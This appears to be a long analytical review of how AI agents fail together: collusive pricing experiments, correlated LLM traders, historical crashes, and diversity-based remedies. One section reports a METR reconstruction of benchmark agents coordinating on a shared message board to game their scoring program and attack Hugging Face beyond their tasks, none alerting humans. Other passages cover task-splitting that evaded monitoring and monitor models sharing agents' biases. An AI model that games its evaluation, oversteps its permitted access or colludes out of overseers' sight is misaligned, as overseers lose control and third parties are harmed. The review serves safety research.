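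The sellers did react to each other afterwards. In rounds 2 to 30, Claude and Gemini sellers lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts. From round 31 they did so only 18% and 22% of the time, respectively, yet profits stayed high. Markets with four Claude sellers gained 79% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, and those with four Gemini sellers 72%. Sellers that rarely punish an undercut don't fit the textbook account of tacit collusion. They seem instead to have reached a price early and kept it. However, Lee only observed undercuts that arose naturally, many of them small, and a large forced cut might have provoked a stronger reaction.

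High prices can also be mistakes. Markets of four GPT-5-nano sellers charged an average of 2.62, which drove away so many customers that the sellers earned less on average than under competition. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium, even though each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit.

An agent's written reasons are therefore weak evidence of what it is doing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), an early experiment, the agents often wrote about avoiding price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of that experiment, that a correlation between such text and high prices doesn't show that the reasoning caused the prices.

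Keppo and colleagues provide better evidence that expectations about the future matter. They used one model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied how far ahead its instructions told it to look. Two patient sellers set prices about 22% above the competitive level, a patient and a short-sighted seller 10% above it, and two short-sighted sellers roughly at it. When one of two patient sellers had less access to its rival's past prices, prices were only 7% above the competitive level. Similarity alone would not predict this smaller gap, because both sellers still ran on the same model. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These group-size results are hard to compare with Anthropic's groups of up to eight, because Anthropic reports matching prices but not how far they exceeded the competitive level.

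How information is presented to an agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices well above cost. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

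### When the shared facts point the wrong way

Agents that can talk freely may still fail to combine what they know. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. Facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

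Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the choice was easy. With 400 episodes, random variation in each figure is at most about 5 percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models.

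The lower scores are about as bad as guessing, or worse, since four agents that each tossed a coin would score 31% if a two–two tie counts as a failure. The discussion may have failed because agents never mentioned their private facts, or because the others ignored those facts once most of the group agreed. Anthropic notes that both happen in human groups. A test of one fully informed agent would have predicted almost perfect results, so a guarantee about the group based on such a test could be wrong. The shared facts act as a shared factor with a bad value, and a vote among agents that rely on them repeats the error.

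### A simulated market for one asset

Traders can also mislead one another's market by relying on the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's order into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − current price) + r.

The first part is corrective because it pushes the price towards the true value, and λ measures how strongly the trader responds to the gap between the two. The remainder, r, is non-corrective and may reflect recent price movements, news or the trader's remaining cash. As in the earlier formula for averages, the variance of the average remainder can't fall below ρσ², where ρ is the average correlation between traders' remainders and σ² is their variance.

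To measure the correlation between models, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios with different price gaps, price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They subtracted each model's linear response to the price gap and compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and the estimated floor for the variance of a large group's average remainder was 0.010. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

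Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. General capability was measured either by a knowledge and reasoning test or by users' ratings of chatbots. A regression on a pair's average capability and on whether its models shared a provider explained 58% of the variation in correlation using the test scores and 47% using the user ratings. Sharing a provider had no significant effect. Kim and colleagues' benchmark results also linked accuracy with shared errors, which makes the finding more believable. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so the usual significance tests overstate how certain the link is.

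Traders can have correlated remainders without making the same mistake. If an analyst's opinion contains useful information, two good traders should both act on it, and this method would count their response as non-corrective. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario. This reduces the random variation that separate traders would have, so the correlation between single answers would be lower than 0.48. The floor would stay at 0.010, because independent noise doesn't change how two models vary together.

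They then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest all ran on the same language model. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as traders running on the model replaced random ones.

| All traders run on | Response to the gap (λ) | Average distance of price from true value |
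|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The most capable of the three models left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result shows that strong similarity between traders can be harmless, or even useful, when they agree on something true.

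The benefit disappeared when all the traders read the same false commentary. In every round, eight messages claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. A trader that believed them would value an asset worth 120 at 92 to 96, and might sell when it should buy. When only language models traded, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as when only random traders did. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

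This was a severe test, because the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. Some of the damage may have come from agents following planted instructions rather than judging news poorly. Ross and colleagues ran only three simulations per condition. They also varied the share of language models rather than the number of traders, so the simulations don't test the prediction that the floor stays the same as the population grows.

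### Three models following the same stocks

Outside a simulation, the Buy and Sell calls that Zhang recorded from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models worth only 1.03 independent voters. To estimate what this costs a majority vote, Zhang assumes that a shared factor with a particular distribution, the beta distribution, sets the models' accuracy on each case. If each model is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

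M = p[p + ρ(1 − p)][3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)] / (1 + ρ).

The models were right 60.1% of the time on average. The formula gives a majority accuracy of 64.9% with ρ = 0 and 60.1% with ρ = 0.96. The observed majority accuracy was 59.9%, so the vote was no better than the average model.

The estimated loss of five percentage points is uncertain, however. It comes from 177 cases, and Zhang judged each call by the stock's price about a month later. Calls on neighbouring days share most of the same price movement, so the data contain much less information than 177 independent cases would. The possible gain from independent voting also depends on the models' true accuracy, and would be only 1.5 points if that accuracy were 53%.

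The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are in general. Zhang compared them only when all three made a Buy or Sell call on the same stock, excluding "hold" decisions. DeepSeek chose Sell in 27.5% of all its calls, compared with 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude. Most of DeepSeek's Sells must have come when at least one other model made no Buy or Sell call, so they don't count as disagreements.

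Models can have highly correlated errors without reasoning similarly. For example, models that always answered Buy would all be wrong about the same stocks. Zhang's three models did somewhat better than always answering Buy. In calm markets, their unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time, while 53.2% of all the recorded stock movements were upward. After a market fall, their unanimous Buys were right 69.0% of the time, while 61.9% of movements were upward. Zhang didn't adjust these differences for risk, so they may partly reflect a preference for stocks that rise faster when the market rises.

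### From the laboratory to real markets

The mechanisms should carry over to real markets more reliably than the numbers. Wherever many agents use the same model with similar instructions, they will draw from similar probabilities, and any shared part of their orders won't average out. The size of that part depends on details that the experiments fixed. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Lee used one prompt and the cheapest models, with their reasoning turned down or off. Keppo and colleagues point out that real sellers differ in their data and in how far ahead they plan, and their results suggest that these differences weaken collusion.

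The simulated pricing markets also leave out forces that limit high prices. Customers follow a fixed formula, and no new seller can enter to undercut the others. Real deployments may also include human review, as in the commercial designs Bichler and colleagues mention, where an agent proposes price changes for an operator to approve.

Other omissions could make laboratory markets look safer than real ones. Ross and colleagues' market has a single asset whose true value doesn't depend on what traders do. In a real market, a fall in one asset can force investors to sell others, and a falling share price can make it harder for a company to raise money. Keppo and colleagues consider pricing by language models too recent to have produced much public data, so the size of these effects outside the laboratory is largely unknown. The later section on real markets covers past crashes and pricing algorithms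 already in use.

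## Observation: markets and incidents outside the laboratory

Traders and shops automated decisions long before language models existed. Their programs were simpler than today's agents, but they handled real money outside controlled experiments.

### Similar funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. These funds used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that their results would not depend on whether the market rose or fell. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) collects press reports of the losses. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

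Khandani and Lo explain the losses with the unwind hypothesis. At least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, probably because of trouble in some unrelated market. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares it owned, and its purchases pushed up the prices of shares it had bet against. Other funds held similar positions, so they lost money and reduced their own holdings, which moved prices further. The similar positions were a shared factor, and each fund's trades affected the others through market prices.

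The funds don't publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo built stand-in portfolios. They ranked about 1,500 US shares by five well-known criteria, such as how cheap a share is relative to the company's accounting value. Each portfolio bought the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth. If real funds were closing positions like these, shares at both ends of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares. Before July, they had never explained more than 5%.

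By the close on 10 August, the portfolios had regained nearly all they had lost since the morning of 6 August, which suggests that forced trading, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. The recovery came too late for many funds that had borrowed heavily. At a leverage ratio of 8 to 1, which was within the common range, one of the five portfolios would have lost about 31% on 8 and 9 August. A fund that halved its positions after such a loss would have regained only about half of it when prices recovered.

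Traders who usually steady the market also seem to have withdrawn. Buying shares that have just fallen and selling those that have just risen normally earns a small profit, but this strategy lost money over short periods that week. Someone who opened such positions on 8 August and held them for five days would have earned 8.2% without extra borrowing. Trading against the crowd was therefore very profitable over those days, but too few traders had the capital or the nerve to do it.

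Khandani and Lo call their account speculative and based only on indirect evidence. They first assumed that some insiders knew what had happened, but later came to think that even the funds involved may not have fully understood it. A fund could test its own model for years without learning how many others held the same shares.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the two US market regulators traced the crash to one investment company's automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program executing the order aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

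High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers. That day, high-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, produced much of the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

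Suppose each contract the program sells leads to h trades in the next minute. Since the program sells 9% of the volume, this feedback multiplies the market's ordinary volume by 1/(1 − 0.09h). The multiplier is 1.8 when h is 5 and 10 when h is 10, and if h exceeds about 11, the volume grows without limit. This is the same chain reaction as in the bounds for weakly dependent agents, and it can occur without a shared model or any messages.

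The cause of the Flash Crash is still in dispute, despite detailed records of who traded what and when. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin judged it unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

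### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied its effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, using the price changes that every station must report to a central database. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in other ways, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the effect.

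Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

A shared bias towards high prices doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also have raised margins at stations without rivals and at those whose only rival had no software. The pattern better fits tacit collusion, in which each program gradually learns that undercutting the other is unprofitable, as happened in some of the laboratory markets. The price data can't confirm this, because they don't show how the programs worked or whether two neighbours had the same supplier. But a trial of the software at one station in a pair would have found no effect on margins, because they rose only when both stations adopted it.

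### A message board among isolated agents

The best-documented case with language models comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using records from about 1,300 of them and more than 70,000 messages and files.

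The agents all installed software from one shared store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed these traces and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined. They mostly wanted to make the benchmark's scoring program accept answers obtained by cheating. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, largely hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

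One agent came to coordinate much of the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. The bounds for weakly dependent agents are very unlikely to hold when hundreds of agents take work from one coordinator.

Activity dropped early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. An observer with only the message counts might have concluded that the agents had stopped on their own.

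### Influence or a common inclination?

The agents may have drawn one another into the attack. But most of them also ran on the same model and had the same kind of impossible task, so they may have been inclined to act alike from the start.

The tasks mattered. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

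Agents also invented the same things separately. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to an empty copy of the software store, which erased an earlier message board. Two days later, agents were communicating through the new copy. They started at least two boards that day, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. Later, two agents created personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without either copying the other. Because no contact between the agents explains these coincidences, a shared inclination is the more likely cause.

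That inclination probably came from training. OpenAI found that its models had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. The main research model had also trained while agents were using an earlier message board, so it retained what it had learned even after the messages were erased.

Other evidence suggests that the agents influenced each other. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to obtain data from Hugging Face. Within hours, the share rose above 90%. Some agents also took risks that made sense only for the group, such as running experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it. It apparently decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise, which can't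 be explained by a wish to pass its own test.

The sudden rise shows that messages mattered, but it doesn't show that the agents persuaded one another. An agent already willing to attack may have lacked a method until someone posted one. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The model found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 25 had an assignment or were sharing out the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR did not check these labels in detail, but they suggest that a common goal motivated more agents than loyalty did.

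One agent gave both explanations when it admitted that the attack was outside its task: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The two causes may also strengthen each other. Agents quickly understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own, and METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. A shared model can therefore help agents communicate as well as give them the same habits. Most plausibly, a common inclination made many agents willing to attack, and the messages led them to choose the same target at the same time.

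### Which agents found the board

METR's evidence on influence has a selection problem. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on it were not typical of those in the test. The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. If it was 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

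Suppose 6% of agents are determined to cheat, only these agents find the board, and 90% of them will attack any target that might help. An investigator who looked only at the board would see nearly every agent there join an attack, even if no agent had persuaded another. Ruling out this explanation would require a comparison with equally determined agents that had the same tasks but no board. METR's records can't provide that comparison, because OpenAI selected them mainly by searching for agents that had used the board.

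Comparing the same agents before and after the method appeared avoids part of this problem, since their inclinations were presumably much the same a few hours earlier. But the crowd began growing at almost the same time as the method appeared, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Some agents did hold back. One saw that another had uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, judged this wrong and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed, so agents could also influence each other towards restraint. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Agents that never tried to cheat would mostly be missing from these records, so refusals were probably more common in the whole population than on the board.

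METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on this model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out deliberate deception. A bias that the model shares with the agents could make their conduct look more innocent than it was.

### Spread between agents and through a shared environment

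The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that safety tests on single agents are often little help in predicting how a group of agents will behave. It gives the example of a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. The agents carried out the tasks, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the individual tasks.

The foundation describes two ways in which many agents could begin to misbehave together. The first is a form of influence, in which a harmful idea or habit passes from agent to agent, as may have happened on the message board. In the second, many agents encounter the same harmful feature of a shared environment, such as a hidden trigger in a company's code or on a popular website. This acts like common noise and needs no contact between agents, so closing every channel between them would not prevent it.

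Ordinary tests could easily miss a trigger of the second kind. If it appears on one web page in 10,000, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen pages has about a 90% chance of missing it. Every agent in a company might still open that page on the same morning.

According to the foundation, safety arguments often rest on evidence that a model has no lasting harmful goal. Such evidence would not rule out either route, because the agents might misbehave only in a particular situation. The foundation recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

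The foundation says the July incident leaves the strength of the spread unclear, because agents that were already cheating may have readily accepted an excuse to continue. It cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, though the foundation adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. It also considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate plotting by agents that wait for a signal to act.

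A more speculative part of the argument is that groups of rogue agents will tend towards ambitious goals, because agents with such goals have more reason to recruit help. The July incident gives this only mixed support. The agents sought help after getting stuck, which fits the argument, but the group stayed focused on its test scores.

### From a case to a rate

These cases show that independence can fail in several ways outside the laboratory. Funds with similar positions can force one another to sell, pricing programs can raise margins when they compete with each other, and agents in separate environments can interact through a shared service. A guarantee that assumes independence therefore needs evidence that each of these mechanisms is blocked or weak in the system it covers.

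It is much harder to estimate how often groups of agents fail. The July incident involved about 1,200 agents, but it is closer to one observation than to 1,200. The agents shared a model, a benchmark and a software store, so one accident of design could affect them all. The earlier message boards are not fully independent cases either, because they arose at the same company and some may have shaped the later model's training.

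The incident also happened under unusual conditions, because OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later evaluation, models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. But the problem is not confined to one company. The foundation notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

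Companies rarely publish tests in which nothing went wrong, but an estimate of the failure rate would have to include them. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of agent groups fail would take about 300 independent group tests without a failure. Three hundred tests of the same model on the same infrastructure would provide weaker evidence, because one hidden flaw could affect them all.

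## Trials of remedies: does variety restore independence?

Making agents different reduces their joint failures only if it changes what makes them fail together. Models from ten different companies will repeat the same false figure if they all read it in the same document. Giving each agent a separate document won't help much if the agents all run on one model that misreads the documents in the same way.

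| Remedy | Shared cause it could remove | What the agents may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | A misleading instruction | The model, its training and the evidence |
| Different models | Habits of one model | Overlapping training data and the evidence |
| Different evidence | An error in one document or data feed | The model's way of misreading documents |
| Separately generated errors | A chance mistake in one output that everyone reads | Any lean that the outputs have in common |

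### Many readings of one document

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many to gain influence. Agents that all summarise one document can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, as Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out. Suppose a document states a company's revenue with an error of variance σ², and each agent that reads it adds a reading error of variance ν². Let γ be the correlation between two agents' reading errors. The average of m reports on that document then has error variance

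σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m.

Adding agents shrinks only the last term, as in the earlier formula for averages. Different prompts or models can lower γ, but only different evidence can reduce the effect of σ².

Bara measured these quantities with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. The model read memos about fictional companies and had to calculate each company's total revenue from three figures, such as one division's sales as a percentage of another's. Revenues averaged 500 and typically varied by 100 either way. The document variance σ² was about 2,500, the reading variance ν² about 5,100 and the correlation γ 0.72.

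With these values, a single report has an error variance of about 7,600. Averaging endless readings of the same memo reduces it only to about 6,200, which is as accurate as averaging 1.2 reports on separate memos. Even if different prompts or models removed all the correlation between reading errors, the average would be only as accurate as about three reports on separate memos, because the memo's own error would remain.

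Bara then combined the reports on each company into an estimate of its revenue, with a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The typical errors in the first three rows below are calculated from the published ratios of actual error to claimed uncertainty.

| Reports | Memos | How the rule treats the reports | Range contains the truth | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Single report | 94% | 63 |
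| 32 | 1 | As independent | 26% | 84 |
| 32 | 1 | As correlated | 94% to 95% | 59 |
| 16 | 16 | As independent | 93% | 23 |

Treating 32 readings of one memo as independent made the estimate worse than using a single reading. The rule also accounts for most revenues being near 500, so it pulls an extreme figure from a single report back towards 500. When 32 reports seem to confirm each other, it hardly adjusts the figure, and the estimate keeps nearly all of their shared error.

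Separate memos worked well partly because Bara generated their errors independently, whereas real documents often copy one another or draw on the same source. In Zinner's tests, described earlier, changing the evidence did not reduce the overlap between failures more than changing the model did.

There is less evidence on varying the prompts. Bara used one prompt in the main tests, so the correlation of 0.72 might fall if the prompts varied. In a pilot, accuracy differed between two styles of prompt, which shows that wording can affect reading errors. But many of the errors came from unreliable arithmetic, which a new prompt would not necessarily fix. For the nine judges described earlier, rewording the instructions hardly changed the result.

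Giving agents different roles has a similar limit. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, cites studies in which agents told to review other agents' work tended to endorse it, particularly when both ran on the same model.

### When reports only look different

Agreement deserves less trust when agents copy one another, as with the three weather agents described earlier, but an operator may not be able to detect copying from the reports alone. Suppose two agents, each right 70% of the time, both predict that a firm will default, and default and survival were equally likely beforehand. The probability that the prediction is right is 70% if one agent copied the other, and 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%, if they judged independently. A rule based only on the two predictions must give the same probability in both cases, so it must be off by at least 7 percentage points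 in one of them.

Bara also tested a system that groups similarly worded reports and counts each group once, using four reports per test. Rewriting the reports' explanations in a different vocabulary, with the estimates unchanged, added 1.4 groups on average. Drawing the reports from four memos instead of one added only 0.04. The system therefore measured style rather than sources. This was a deliberate stress test of one system, and in ordinary use similar wording may still be a useful clue to a shared source. A record of which documents each agent read would be more reliable, though it could miss an unrecorded common source.

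### Choosing models that fail differently

Thousands of outputs from a model may reveal more about it than a few would. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to infer how differently two models produce their answers. They had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended chat prompts 50 times, then used a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting patterns in it.

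If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes and together compress to 1,600, the distance between them is 0.6. The distance is lower when the answers share more patterns. Length and the mix of characters also affect it, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the characters of each answer in random order. They subtracted the distance predicted from the scrambled versions, and the remainder is the diversity score.

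Pairs of models with a high uncorrected distance shared slightly more wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, whereas pairs with a high corrected diversity score shared fewer. With the models' accuracy and the similarity of their answers' meaning held fixed, the average correlation between the diversity score and shared wrong answers was −0.22 (interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but one of that average size explains only about 5% of the remaining differences in how pairs rank. Controlling for meaning with two stronger measures weakened the average correlation to −0.13 and −0.11.

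How the score compares with simpler guides is only partly known:

- **Developer labels.** Tieman and Markou call these weak proxies for independence but did not test them against the score. The benchmark studies described earlier disagree about how closely failure groups follow companies.
- **Family relationships.** PhyloLM, a method that infers how models are related from the first few characters of their outputs, showed no clear association with shared wrong answers among the 30 models available for that test. However, the diversity score's own association was also too uncertain there to rule out zero.
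- **Raw agreement.** How often two models agreed, after a correction for chance, ranked pairs almost exactly as their shared wrong answers did (rank correlation of 0.93 or more on each of eight benchmarks). This isn't a forecast, because both measures used the same answers. The diversity score is mainly useful when no suitable test questions exist.

Tieman and Markou also used the score to choose committees of five. They took the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible committees and compared them with others whose members were about equally accurate. A committee answered only if at least three members agreed. Per 100 questions, the diverse committees gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones, while the others gave 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct. Wrong answers fell most on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, where the diverse committees gave 4.3 fewer per 100 questions. But they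 also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers there and left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

The best single member of a diverse committee, selected using a different set of questions, was right 84.7% of the time. Accepting the most common answer, even without a majority, raised the committee's score only to 78.1%. Variety therefore improved the vote, but weak members lowered accuracy by more than variety raised it. A single agent can outperform a vote even when the voters are fully independent. In the first section's example, the majority of three independent voters is right 89.6% of the time, so a single agent that is right 92% of the time would beat them.

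The gain may also have been small because there was little variety to choose from. The 38 models came from 20 providers, but their answers differed only modestly in meaning.

### Giving everyone a separate mistake

When many agents or people read the same AI-written summary, its mistakes affect them all, acting as common noise. Writing a separate summary for each reader could replace one shared error with many individual ones. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) compares the two arrangements in a simulated population of N members whose opinions lie between −1 and 1. Each member responds partly to the others and partly, with weight λ, to a summary of everyone's opinions.

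A new summary appears after every interval of length h, and its position is wrong by a random amount with variance s². During one interval, a shared error ξ moves the average opinion by λhξ. Over a total time T there are T/h such moves, so their combined variance is

λ²s²hT.

The population size N does not appear in this formula. When each reader has a separate error, ξ becomes the average of N independent errors and the variance falls to λ²s²hT/N. In the simulations, the variance was about 0.001 at every population size when the error was shared. With separate errors, it fell to about 0.000001 for 960 members.

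These results assume that every summary stays close enough to its readers' opinions to attract them. In this model, readers ignore a summary moderately far from their own opinion and move away from one that is very far. A single large error can therefore change how a reader responds. Araújo tested Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, which are occasionally large, and counted the runs in which at least one reader's response changed.

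| Population | Shared summary | Separate summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% of runs | 20% of runs |
| 480 | 6% of runs | 94% of runs |

Separate summaries give a large error more chances to occur. If each reader independently had a 0.6% chance of switching during a run, at least one would switch in about 17% of runs with 30 readers and 94% with 480. Separate summaries are still safer when one reader's switch does little harm. But if a single switch can cause serious damage, as when any agent can delete a database, a shared summary may be safer, although its rare large errors would reach every reader at once.

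The fall in variance also depends on the errors being independent, which they may not be when the outputs come from one model. If the errors were as correlated as the reading errors in Bara's experiment, writing separate summaries would remove at most 28% of the variance. It would also not remove a constant bias, such as a tendency to overstate the popularity of a minority view. Araújo did not fit the stylised model to any real AI system, so the percentages are not forecasts.

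### When the shared cause isn't the model

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested several remedies in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' investments. The agents hold 5% of a market of 20 shares, whose price movements come from 33 years of real US data. Each agent forms a view of the shares, adjusts the client's portfolio and checks its risk every day. Some agents automatically sell when prices become more volatile or when a client's losses pass a limit.

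One provider supplies the model for 80.5% of the agents, which matches its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors. Even perfect variety among providers would raise this number only to 3.5, because models from different providers also share part of their views.

The table shows how each remedy changed extreme selling, measured by the market fall the agents cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The last column shows the change in clients' yearly return after costs and an allowance for risk. The margins are 95% intervals.

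| Remedy | Extreme selling | Client return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally used providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| More personalised views | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise in views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Varied risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Limit on the agents' total trading | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
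| Spread trades, varied rules and trading limit together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

Changing providers did not reduce extreme selling, because the agents' views mostly move money from one share to another. The whole market falls when many agents cut their risk at once, which they do in this model because their risk rules respond to the same volatility. Adding random noise made agents trade far more often, so clients paid for the extra trades without gaining any protection.

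The best remedy also depended on the type of rule. When all agents reacted to volatility, varying the rules cut extreme selling by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. When all agents reacted to losses, varying the rules cut it by only 8%, which could be due to chance, while spreading trades cut it by 34%. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the reverse, so someone who relied on it without testing the full system could easily have chosen the wrong remedy.

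Together, the three remedies cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Their effect on client returns was less consistent, so Kohli concludes only that the combination has no measurable cost. The trading limit has a greater drawback when used alone, since it restricted trading on 14.6% of days, compared with 0.7% in the combination.

Variety among providers helped when only one provider failed. A false pessimistic signal sent only to the dominant provider's agents pushed the market down by at most 1.05%. The same signal sent to one of ten equal providers pushed it down by 0.19%. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, no matter how the agents were divided among them.

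The agents in this simulation follow fixed formulas instead of running on language models, and no investors anticipate their sales or trade against them. The reductions may therefore not be the same size in a real market. The conclusion that agents with different models can still act together if they follow the same rules at the same time is more likely to hold in general.

### Deliberately different goals

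A more radical proposal is to vary agents' goals and values. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), Hector Zenil and colleagues argue in *PNAS Nexus* for "agentic neurodivergence", an ecosystem of AI systems that differ in this way. No single system would dominate, and if one began to behave harmfully, others could counter it.

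In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, an earlier version of the work, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue that a generally intelligent system must be able to run any computation. Results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing imply that no general method can predict everything such systems will do. The researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment with human values, so people should manage misalignment through competition. However, even without a method that works for every program, engineers can sometimes prove that a particular program obeys a particular rule.

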